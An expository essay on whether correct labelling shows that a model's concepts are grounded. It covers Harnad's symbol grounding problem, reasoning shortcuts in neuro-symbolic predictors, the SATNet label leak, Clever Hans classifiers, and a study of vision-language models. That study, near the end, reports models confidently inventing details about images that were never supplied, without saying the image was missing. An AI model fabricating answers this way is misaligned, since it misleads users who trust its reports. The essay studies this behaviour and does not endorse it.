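# Does correct labelling show that a model's concepts are grounded in the world?

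## What does it mean for a model's concept to be grounded?

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, grounding is the relation that makes a symbol or an internal state about something in the world without an outside interpreter to supply the link. The word "cow" on a page is about cows because readers interpret it that way, whereas a person's thought about a cow needs no interpreter. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than forty years over whether a computer's symbols are more like the word or the thought. Neural networks have given them a new case, because these programs can correctly name the contents of photographs using inner workings that no one designed. It is easier to check that a name is correct than to say what it proves about those workings.

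### From the animal to the label

When a camera photographs a cow, light reflected from the animal reaches the sensor, which records it as a grid of pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A network that labels photographs receives only these numbers. Its first layer multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same, and so on through the network. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called a pattern of activity, and these patterns are the network's internal states. The last layer converts the final pattern into a score for each name on a fixed list, and the network outputs the name with the highest score, in this case "cow".

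During training, a program compares the network's output with the name a person gave the photograph, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. It repeats this over a great many photographs. The program checks only the final output, so if the label matches, the weights stay roughly as they are, whatever the patterns in between were responding to. The network can therefore learn to label cows by their outline or by anything else in the pixels that goes along with the human labels.

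In a labelling task, a system receives an input and must output the right name for it. Success depends only on the outputs, whereas the question of whether the state behind an output is about cows concerns that state's content. Philosophers use "content" to mean what a representation is about, and therefore what would make it correct or incorrect.

### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

This worry predates image networks by decades. Early artificial intelligence used symbol systems, in which a program combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, and people can systematically interpret the tokens as meaning something. In arithmetic, for example, the rules apply to the mark "2". Nothing about the mark itself is twofold, but people interpret it as the number two.

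In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined doing by hand what such a program does. He sits in a room and receives strings of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese, so he follows rules that match the shapes he receives to shapes he should send back. The rules are good enough that a Chinese speaker outside could not tell his replies from a native speaker's, however long they corresponded. Searle still understands none of the messages. He concluded that a computer running the same program does not understand them either, because it does nothing that he did not do.

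One answer to Searle's argument, known as the System Reply, is that meaning might be present in the whole process without Searle being aware of it. In his encyclopedia entry *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (2003), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad rejects this reply as a restatement of the thesis that Searle disputes. But he grants that Searle's argument appeals to consciousness, because it relies on what the symbols mean to Searle himself. This leaves a gap in the argument, since a state might be about something without anyone being aware of it.

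In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, an example that doesn't depend on what the man in the Chinese room notices. Every entry leads only to more Chinese characters. Learning a second language this way would be very hard but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, drawing on a language they already know and their experience of the world. Learning a first language this way looks hopeless, and adding the whole of Chinese literature to the dictionary would not help. A purely symbolic program is in the position of the first-language learner. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how its symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

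Not every word has to be grounded directly in the world. Harnad's later blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023) reports work on the structure of dictionaries in which about 1,000 words, once connected to the world by some means other than definition, were enough to reach all the rest through definitions.

### Harnad's proposal

In his 1990 paper, Harnad distinguishes two human abilities, using horses as an example. Discrimination is the ability to tell one horse from another and judge how alike they are. Identification is the ability to call a horse a horse and not a mule. He argues that the two abilities need different kinds of internal representation.

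A system needs iconic representations for discrimination, which means telling inputs apart. These are analogue copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses. The system compares two horses by overlaying their icons and registering the mismatch. Icons don't work for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, as those of horses and mules do. To identify a horse, the system has to reduce the icon to the invariant features that reliably separate members of the category from the non-members it might confuse with them. A detector for those features outputs a categorical representation, and the name "horse" attaches to that representation. Names can then be combined to ground new ones. A person who can identify horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight, and the word "zebra"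 inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

Harnad proposed that neural networks could find the invariant features. A network receives icons together with feedback on their names, and adjusts its weights until it no longer confuses the categories. This is close to how the cow network learned, so on a quick reading, a network that has learned to call cows "cow" has connected the name to the animal.

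Harnad says that a system that only sorts and names has "an inert taxonomy". Its "horse" is an arbitrary response that reliably occurs when horses are present. It does not yet mean "this is a horse", because it does not combine with other symbols into propositions. The features that the network learns to use are also provisional, because they only have to distinguish between the alternatives it has met. If the cows it met always stood on grass and the alternatives never did, grass would distinguish cows as reliably as horns and hooves, and nothing in the procedure would favour the animal's own features.

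### Five things called grounding

Present-day networks compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, whereas older programs used discrete symbols. Harnad thought in 1990 that this difference spared networks the grounding problem, as long as they were not meant to be symbol systems. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree. They argue that numbers that lead only to other numbers are no better grounded than characters that lead only to other characters. They also found that writers use "grounding" for five different relations. The table applies these to the word "cow".

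| Kind of grounding | What it connects | With "cow" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referential | a representation and a thing or property in the world | the internal state and actual cows |
| Sensorimotor | a concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | the word and stored views of cows, or the movements of milking |
| Relational | a word and other words | "cow" with "calf", "milk" and "cattle" |
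| Communicative | the ways two speakers use a word | a farmer and a vet settling whether "cow" covers heifers |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of facts | "cow" and its entry in a livestock database |

One argument for referential grounding is by elimination: other kinds of grounding don't explain how a word comes to be about something in the world. A database entry about cattle is itself a representation, so its connection to cattle also needs explaining. Agreement among speakers about a word depends on what the word already means to each of them. Relations among words are not enough either, because indefinitely many networks of words are internally consistent, and consistency alone doesn't determine which one fits the actual world. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to a sensory state but doesn't explain what connects that state to anything outside.

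That last step matters most for a network with a camera, because having pixels doesn't by itself show that the network's states refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would link every word to sights, sounds and movements. It would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anything could, but it would have dealt only with recordings, so whether its states referred to the things recorded would remain an open question. Similarly, a state in a network trained on photographs can respond very reliably to a pattern of brown and white pixels without being about an animal.

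The elimination is a little unfair as a criticism of Harnad, because he connects his icons and categories to the world through a causal chain that runs from the object through the senses to the inner state, with a history of interaction behind it. In his 2023 reply he agrees that grounding concerns the link between words and their referents, and he takes that link to be the capacity to recognise and manipulate the things themselves. He disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about whether a model that learns only from text can have it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, also accepts their choice of referential grounding but denies that language models have it, arguing that the connection to the world begins in an organism's encounters, such as a cat's with a mouse, and that words are connected only later. They all thus agree on which relation is in dispute, though they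 disagree about much else. A labelling task raises a question about the same relation, since we doubt whether the cow network's state is tied to cows or to something else.

Theories of content address what referential grounding requires. The peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that a state must have a causal link to the world that carries information, and a history of being selected for carrying that information.

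### Grounded does not mean conscious

Many discussions treat grounding and understanding as the same thing. *Understanding AI* (2024) moves from the claim that language models have an elementary semantic grounding to the claim that they understand language, linking the two only with "in other words". Harnad distinguishes them. In the 2003 entry, he defines grounding as the capacity to pick out what a symbol refers to, and holds that it is necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient. On his view, a robot might live among people for a lifetime and pick out everything it had a word for, yet mean nothing by the words because it lacked consciousness. He says he has no idea what function consciousness could serve. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are just as firm that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding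 or experience.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is good for if it is no evidence of understanding. For a labelling network, the answer is fairly plain. What a state is about determines what counts as a mistake, and what it actually responds to determines how the network will behave on photographs unlike those it was trained on. Harnad allowed that an engineer who wants only performance has no reason to demand meaning from a program's symbols, though he suspected that grounded systems would perform better. An engineer who also wants the network to find cows in next year's photographs has a reason to care about the link between its states and what they are about.

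### Two criteria and the gap between them

Someone could use either of two criteria to judge whether the cow network has a grounded concept. Under the behavioural criterion, correct labelling is enough for a concept to be grounded. Under the representational criterion, a concept is grounded only if an internal state stands in the right relation to the feature it is there to represent. The criteria can agree about many systems. They conflict only when the labels are correct but the relation is missing, and the possibility of such cases is the loophole.

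Harnad's paper explains how names get their grounding entirely in terms of inner representations, but the tests he proposes measure what a system can do. They check whether its symbols form a proper symbol system, and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. (He adds in a note that a system with the full human range of these abilities would pass the "Total Turing Test", a version of the Turing test that covers dealings with objects as well as conversation.) He knew that a system's behaviour can fit a rule that the system doesn't represent. A thermostat acts in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" without representing that rule. Similarly, a network may act in accordance with "say 'cow' when there is a cow" without containing any state that is tied to cows.

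The simplest form of the loophole is a state that tracks nothing in the present input. A state tracks a feature if it varies with the feature's presence and absence. If a test folder happens to hold only photographs of cows, a network stuck in a single state can score 100 per cent by producing the same pattern and the word "cow" for every photograph. A less artificial example involves a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. If the model is asked what animal the farmer in the picture is milking, "a cow" is a sensible answer even with the picture blacked out. The state behind the answer may depend on the wording of the question and on nothing in the image.

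More often the worry is that the state tracks something real but unintended. Suppose a network is trained on 500 photographs of cows, all on pasture, and 500 of camels, all on sand. The intended feature, which the label names, is being a cow. Green ground is a proxy feature, meaning that it accompanies the intended feature throughout the data and so yields the same labels. If the network's "cow" state tracks green ground, the network labels every training photograph correctly but labels a cow on a beach "camel". The state is still connected to the world and may be well grounded, but in grass rather than in cows.

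Harnad was not very worried by a similar case, which he borrowed from the philosopher Saul Kripke. He notes that people might first have applied the word "gold" to fool's gold and could still have worked their way to the real metal, because the early features were close enough to start from and later discoveries would correct them. But a network whose weights no longer change cannot learn from later discoveries, so it will go on applying "cow" to meadows.

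A state can also track a real and relevant feature while the people studying the network have given it the wrong name. Suppose the network outputs "cow" whenever two internal states are both active, one tracking udders and the other broad muzzles, and that only cows show both. A researcher inspects the network and names the udder state "muzzle" and the muzzle state "udder". The final label is still correct on old and new photographs, whether or not they show a beach. The researcher can correct the mistake by swapping the two names, without changing the network.

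If a researcher mistakenly swaps the captions on a model's states, that is probably not a failure of grounding. Grounding by definition holds without an interpreter's help, and if an interpreter's help cannot create it, an interpreter's mistake should not be able to destroy it. Harnad calls the habit of finding one's own meanings in a machine the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", and the researcher has fallen into this habit. There may also be no right caption to find. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a network's states have contents that match no human concept, because training selected them under pressures unlike any that shaped human thought. A state could then be firmly tied to some regularity in how cattle look for which English has no word, and every English name for it would be somewhat wrong.

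A wrong name for an internal state is harder to excuse when the name is part of the system's own output. If the network prints "cow, because: muzzle" beside a photograph in which the muzzle is out of frame, it has given the user a false statement. It matters little to the user that the state behind the statement was accurately tracking an udder.

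## How can every label be right while the concepts behind it are wrong?

Researchers build models that output their reasons along with their answers, such as "cow, because: muzzle", for uses like driving and medical diagnosis, where people will want to know the reasons for a decision. These models are called neuro-symbolic predictors because each one joins a neural network to a rule in symbolic logic. The network, or concept extractor, turns an image into values for a short list of named concepts. The rule, which a person has written in advance, then computes the label using only those values.

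This design makes the loophole easy to study because a neuro-symbolic predictor, unlike the cow network, has a list of concepts to compare with the truth. Researchers can go through every way those concepts could be wrong and check which of these errors leave all the labels right. There are often a great many, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive, so training normally checks only the final label, as it did with the cow network.

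### A car that stops for the wrong reason

The usual example is a self-driving car, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses throughout its overview of the research. In the simplest version, the extractor receives an image from a dashboard camera and outputs two yes-or-no values, which its designers named "pedestrian" and "red light". The rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go.

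The road can be in four situations: empty, red light only, pedestrian only, or both. The extractor's two values can also form four readings. If the extractor gives the same reading to every image of a given situation, it amounts to a map from situations to readings, and there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 such maps.

On an empty road the car must go, and only the reading "neither" produces "go". In the other three situations (a red light, a pedestrian, or both) the car must stop, and any of the three readings "red light", "pedestrian" and "both" produces "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps keep every label correct. One of them is the intended map, which reads every situation correctly. The other 26 each misread at least one situation, yet the car still stops and goes exactly when it should. The table shows the intended map and three of the others.

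| On the road | Intended | Swapped | Merged | Scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | both |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | red light |
| both | both | both | red light | pedestrian |

More images of the same kind would not help choose between these columns, because the count is already based on the assumption that the training images cover all four situations.

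In the swapped map, as in the udders and muzzles example, each value tracks a real and relevant feature under the other's name. In the merged map, the "red light" value tracks whether there is any reason to stop, which is a real feature of the road but not the intended one. The "pedestrian" value in the same map is always "no", so it tracks nothing in the image. A single extractor can therefore contain two forms of the loophole. In the scrambled map, the "pedestrian" value tracks red lights, and the "red light" value is "yes" when there is exactly one reason to stop and "no" when there are two. People would be unlikely to name that last feature, but the labels are as correct as in the other columns.

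The rule computes the label from the reading alone, so every label can be right only if the reading for an empty road differs from the readings for the other situations. Perfect labelling therefore proves that the two values together distinguish a road where the car must stop from one where it may go. It does not prove which value makes that distinction possible, or that either value tracks pedestrians.

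In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the names determine where each value enters the rule. The word "or" makes the two places interchangeable, so the swap is harmless until the rule changes. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine moving the extractor to an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. All three faulty maps in the table read a lone pedestrian as a red light, so with any of them the ambulance would drive on towards the person. The problem is milder in the ordinary car, whose explanation for stopping would cite a red light when there was none. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in the overview that shortcuts do no damage where people want only accurate labels under an unchanged rule.

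### The formal definition

The 2023 paper gives the name "reasoning shortcut" to concepts that are wrong in this way. Formally, a reasoning shortcut is a distribution p_θ(C | X) that meets two conditions:

L(p_θ, D, K) = max_θ′ L(p_θ′, D, K)  and  p_θ(C | X) ≢ p*(G | X)

X is the image, C is the set of concept values inside the model, and G is the set of true ones. The network's weights are θ, and p_θ(C | X) gives the probabilities that the network assigns to each possible reading of an image. The corresponding distribution for the true concepts is p*(G | X). For a clear photograph of a lone pedestrian, it puts all its probability on "pedestrian only". D is the training set of images and labels, and K, for "knowledge", is the rule. L is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The first condition is that no other weights θ′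 would give a higher L. The second is that the extractor's distribution, p_θ(C | X), is not identical (≢) to the true one, p*(G | X).

The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. If a half-trained network misses pedestrians at dusk, further training can correct its wrong labels, but a network that relies on a shortcut has no wrong labels left to correct.

The hand count is a case of a general formula in the same paper. It rests on two assumptions: that one can recover the true concepts from the image, whatever the weather or the camera angle, and that the true concepts settle the label. The number of maps with perfect labels is then

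Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) }

Here g is a true situation, α is a map from situations to readings, and A is the set of maps the network can learn. β is the rule that turns concept values into a label, and supp(G) is the set of situations that occur in the training data. The expression 1{…} equals 1 for a map that meets the condition in braces and 0 otherwise. The total includes the intended map, so the overview subtracts one to count only the shortcuts.

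When the network can learn any map and the data cover every situation, a label shared by M situations multiplies the number of maps that get every label right by M^M. In the driving example, one situation leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 such maps. If stop signs become a third reason to stop, seven situations lead to "stop", and the number of maps rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

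These are only the extractors that assign all their probability to a single reading. Others spread it over several. An extractor might assign a probability of one to a pedestrian who is really there and one half to a red light, whether or not a red light is present. The car still stops every time. Any other probability for the red light would work equally well, so there are infinitely many such mixtures.

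The overview has since applied the term "shortcut" to the map α instead of the extractor. Under this definition, a model may also have a shortcut if it identifies the concepts correctly in every training situation but misidentifies them in a combination that never occurred in training. That looks more like an ordinary failure to generalise, though the training labels cannot reveal it either.

### Where the freedom comes from

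Four things determine how many shortcuts a task allows: the rule, the coverage of the training data, the range of maps the network can learn, and the training objective.

The rule matters most. If the car had to output the number 2 × pedestrian + red light, each of the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 would fit only one reading, so only the intended map would give the correct labels. A second task can also rule out some of the wrong maps. Suppose the car must also sound its horn whenever there is a pedestrian, and it computes this from the same two values. A red light alone now requires a stop without the horn, which only the reading "red light" produces. Each of the two situations with a pedestrian requires a stop with the horn, which the readings "pedestrian" and "both" each produce. The number of maps that give the correct labels falls to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. In all four, the "pedestrian" value is always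 right, but the "red light" value can still be wrong when a pedestrian is present, because neither label then depends on it. A second task that used the old rule, such as flashing the brake lights for a pedestrian or a red light, would not rule out any maps.

Gaps in the training data give the model more freedom in how it reads the images. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the model can read that situation in any of the four ways, and the count rises from 27 to 36. In an example from the overview, a model must output the sum of handwritten digits shown in images. If the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every such alternative, because 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the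 remaining digits.

The training objective matters because it can measure more than whether the labels are correct. If a second network had to redraw each image from the concept values, the merged map would do badly because it assigns the same values to three different scenes, but the swapped map would pass. Six of the 27 maps distinguish all four situations, and only one of those is the intended map.

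The strongest measure in this example is to limit what the network can learn. Suppose each internal value can depend only on its true counterpart, so the "pedestrian" value can respond only to pedestrians. Both values must be "no" on an empty road, so each is "no" whenever its counterpart is absent. When there is a pedestrian but no red light, the "pedestrian" value must be "yes", because nothing else could make the car stop. For the same reason, the "red light" value must be "yes" when there is a red light but no pedestrian. The first task alone now leaves only one map, the intended one.

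This restriction assumes much of what we wanted to find out, because it fixes in advance which feature each value depends on. If each value may depend on only one true feature, but designers do not specify which, the swapped map is possible again and the count is 2. With digits, designers can impose the restriction by giving the network one digit at a time. This is harder with a street scene, where the pedestrian and the traffic light appear in the same picture.

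### Label error and concept error

A low label error does not, in general, limit how wrong the concepts can be. Marconato and colleagues restate in the overview a theorem by Yang and others that shows this. It uses the number of readings that the rule excludes for each label, averaged over the labels in the data. In the driving example, "go" excludes 3 of the 4 readings and "stop" excludes 1, so the average is 2 if the car stops half of the time. If every label left only one reading, the average would be 3, which is the maximum. The theorem is that whenever the average is below the maximum, some extractor has zero label error and unlimited concept error.

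The theorem assumes that the labels depend on the image only through the true concepts, that the model uses the correct rule, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any extractor. An extractor can have unlimited concept error and still read some situations correctly, because the error is measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor assigns to the true reading, which is infinite if that probability is zero in any situation that occurs. The swapped extractor, for example, has infinite concept error but reads two of the four situations correctly. The theorem shows only that such an extractor exists, not whether training would produce it.

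Without the assumption of unlimited flexibility, the result can be quite different. The overview also reports a bound by Wang and others for models that apply the same network separately to each of k independent parts of the input, such as the two digits in a sum. The bound requires that when all the parts share the same value, the rule gives a different label for each value. Addition does this, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. As the label error approaches zero, the share of wrong concepts is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error. For two digits, a label error of 1 in 10,000 would limit the concept error to 1 in 100, up to a constant factor. So correct labels can be good evidence of correct concepts if the rule and the network meet these conditions.

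Some labelling rules, such as parity, can give the right labels even when a network has the wrong concepts. The parity of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping both bits doesn't change their parity, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still labels every pair correctly.

### Checking a rule in advance

Since so much depends on the rule, it would be useful to know before training whether it leaves any freedom. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, which is a search for all the assignments that meet a list of conditions. In their opening example, four network outputs must stand for the digits 0 to 3, each digit once. The first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the two in the middle. The intended assignment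 is 0, 1, 2, 3, but seven others also satisfy the rule. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two of the eight. (The paper gives four, but a fixed 1 also fixes its partner as 2.)

A rule has a shortcut if swapping two values turns one valid assignment into another. Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for such swaps is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts, because the check can miss longer cycles. For example, suppose each of three outputs must be one step after the last, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. The valid assignments are 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1. Cycling all three values turns one into another, but swapping just two never does.

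One rival assignment proves that a shortcut exists, and it is quick to verify once found. But deciding that there is no rival is coNP-complete, which means that every known method can, in the worst case, require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper nevertheless presents a program that does this check exactly, and tests it on eight benchmark domains. Most of the paper's analysis covers only one-to-one assignments, so it leaves out mergers. It also needs an explicit rule and a list of intended concepts, neither of which an ordinary image classifier has.

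### What trained networks learn

In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues tested whether training leads to shortcuts in practice. They used three kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor. During training, DeepProbLog uses the rule to compute the probability of each label, the Semantic Loss penalises concepts that conflict with the rule, and Logic Tensor Networks convert it into degrees of truth. Their tasks included the parity of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits, and the training data for both covered every combination. They trained each kind of model repeatedly until they had 30 that were close to perfect on the labels, then counted how many had learned a shortcut. On parity, every model had. On sums, the share was 96.7 per cent for DeepProbLog, 82.9 per cent for the Semantic Loss and 100 per cent for Logic Tensor Networks.

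Difficulty recognising images cannot explain the parity result, because that network's input was the three true bits, not images, and it could have succeeded by copying them. When the researchers restricted each internal concept to its own part of the input, the share of shortcuts fell to 0 for both tasks and all three methods.

The restriction was not enough in another experiment, where the models trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with only even digits and 8 with only odd digits. A network can read the even digits as odd and the odd digits as even and still get every training sum right. For example, 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. Models with the Semantic Loss scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, measured by F1, which combines missed and false identifications. The bound for addition requires the digits to occur independently, which they do not in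 these pairs.

The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Adding concept annotations to its training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so anyone choosing between the two models by action score would have picked the one with the worse concepts. This is weaker evidence than the digits provide, because a model that scores 71.4 still gets some labels wrong and could learn from them, and the formal definition applies only at the maximum. Stronger evidence is that, for some actions, the network predicted the same concepts for every true combination of concepts in the training images, much as the merged map does.

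### SATNet and the leaked labels

Researchers had already encountered a grounding problem in SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. In 2019 its creators attached it to an image network and reported that the combination solved 63.2 per cent of Sudoku puzzles from pictures of handwritten digits. The system seemed to have learned from the puzzles alone which picture stood for which digit.

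In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023; first appeared 2020) found that the published code supplied digit labels during training. It compared all 81 cells of the output with the finished grid, including the cells already filled in at the start. This is harmless when the puzzle consists of symbols, because the SATNet layer leaves those cells unchanged. When the puzzle consists of pictures, any mismatch in those cells corrects the part of the network that reads digits, so that part receives a label for each picture. When Chang and colleagues excluded these cells from the comparison, accuracy on picture puzzles fell to 0 per cent in both training and testing, while accuracy on symbol puzzles stayed at 97.6 per cent.

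Even with the leak, 8 of 10 training runs failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the network first learned to read digits from the leaked labels and only later began to solve puzzles. Without the leak the answers were wrong as well, so this was not a reasoning shortcut. But the original success had misled people about where the network's concepts came from. Human labels had supplied the link between pictures and digits, and nobody could have told that from the puzzle score.

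Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, found a way to do without the leak. They first sorted the pictures into groups by appearance, without any labels, and the groups matched the true digits with 95 per cent accuracy. SATNet could learn the rules of Sudoku without names for the groups, because a finished grid stays valid if all its 4s and 7s are exchanged, or if the nine digits are renamed in any of the 9! = 362,880 possible ways. To match each group to its digit, the researchers added a training objective that compared SATNet's answers in the blank cells with the correct digits. The system solved 64.8 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the original had with the leak.

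Topan and colleagues claim to have solved the symbol grounding problem for visual Sudoku. Their problem is narrower than Harnad's, since they only need to connect each picture with the right variable in a puzzle. Their solution also depends heavily on its first step, which sorts the pictures into groups. The same sorting method can group handwriting by the slant or thickness of the strokes, and the researchers chose the grouping by digit shape. The labels in the blank cells could then determine the names of the nine groups, but only because the groups already corresponded to digits.

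## Do trained image models give right answers for the wrong reasons?

Unlike the driving network and the digit readers, most image models have no named concepts that researchers could check against the truth. To find out what a correct label depends on, they have to alter or remove part of the image and see whether the label changes, or trace the label back through the network.

### The horse classifier

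This worry predates computers. Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans became a scientific sensation because he could supposedly count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how careful examination showed that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions and could not answer when he could not see a face. His correct answers depended on something in the world, but not on the quantity he was supposed to be counting.

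Machine learning researchers use the name Clever Hans for models that solve a task with an unintended cue, and one of their best examples also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network that had already trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that sorts images using a summary of their local patterns of light and dark. On horses, the network scored 81.60 and the older classifier 80.45 in average precision, a measure out of 100 of how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The difference was not statistically significant.

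The researchers then divided each output score among the parts of the model that contributed to it, and repeated this step by step back to the pixels. This produced a heatmap in which the pixels' shares add up to the score. For the neural network, the heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. For the older classifier, it highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The photographs came from the website Flickr, and about a fifth of the horse pictures had one of these tags. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the challenge nor its participants noticed this for many years.

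Editing the pictures confirmed the evidence from the heatmaps that the older classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled it "horse". These tests used individual pictures, and a tag on a fifth of the images cannot by itself explain a score of 80. But the researchers also grouped the heatmaps for all the horse pictures and found that the classifier often relied on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. Only one of the four groups centred on a horse and rider.

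So two classifiers could have nearly the same score on horses while only one of them depended mainly on horses. But the better one, a neural network, had learned to use plain strips of blue as a sign of an aeroplane. It needed square inputs, so the software filled out each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which usually made such strips in pictures of aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

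A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays can make the same mistake. Technicians put markers on the films, and if one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, the classifier can score well by recognising the hospital from its marker.

### Real patterns that people cannot see

A copyright tag has nothing to do with horses, but other proxy features are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can switch a network's label from "dog" to "cat". The altered picture, called an adversarial example, seems to prove that the network's "cat" state was never tied to cats.

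Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network may be responding to something real. They describe "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label very well in ordinary photographs but that a tiny change to the pixels can remove or reverse. In one experiment, they altered images until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a second network on the altered images with those labels. For example, a picture of a dog that the first network now took for a cat was labelled "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, but the second network could still label unaltered photographs well. It must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for real cats.

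This makes it harder to say what counts as a wrong reason. A non-robust feature is real, like the green ground behind the cows, but unlike the ground or the website's tag, it may be part of the animal, such as a fine texture in its fur. The network is still fragile, since anyone who can alter the pixels can change its answer.

Researchers disagree about how many adversarial examples work like this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues for a stricter standard, under which a network should be able to learn good general representations from these patterns alone if they were as useful as ordinary features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some attacks exploit non-robust features but identifies others, which it calls "adversarial bugs", that only exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. We therefore can't tell from an adversarial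 example alone whether the network was tracking a real pattern.

### Correct answers with no image

A vision-language model's cue may be in the question rather than the image, as in the example of the farmer milking a cow. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by leaving out the images.

Researchers first sent models 200 questions about pictures that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the number of a Texas licence plate and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The researchers call an answer a mirage if it neither expresses doubt nor mentions that there is no image. On average, the models gave mirages for more than 60 per cent of the questions. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models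 gave them 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

The models had to invent these answers, but the same behaviour can also produce correct ones. The researchers tested four leading models of the time (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six standard sets of test questions, or benchmarks. Three covered general subjects, two of them using video, and three covered medicine and microscopy. Each model took every benchmark once with the images and once without them, and the prompt did not mention that they were missing. The "mirage score" is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On average the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent.

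### How much of the score is chance

The mirage score is a ratio with no correction for guessing. If each question has four options, random answers are right 25 per cent of the time, so a model that scores 60 per cent with images would keep 42 per cent of its accuracy by choosing at random. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because the 430 questions used from it are all yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 75 per cent on them with images could keep two thirds of that accuracy by guessing.

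For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of correct answers without images, which makes it possible to correct for chance. The last column below does this by subtracting the chance level from both accuracies before dividing. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and chance level | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
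| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA, 20 | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, 20 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, 20 | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20 | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
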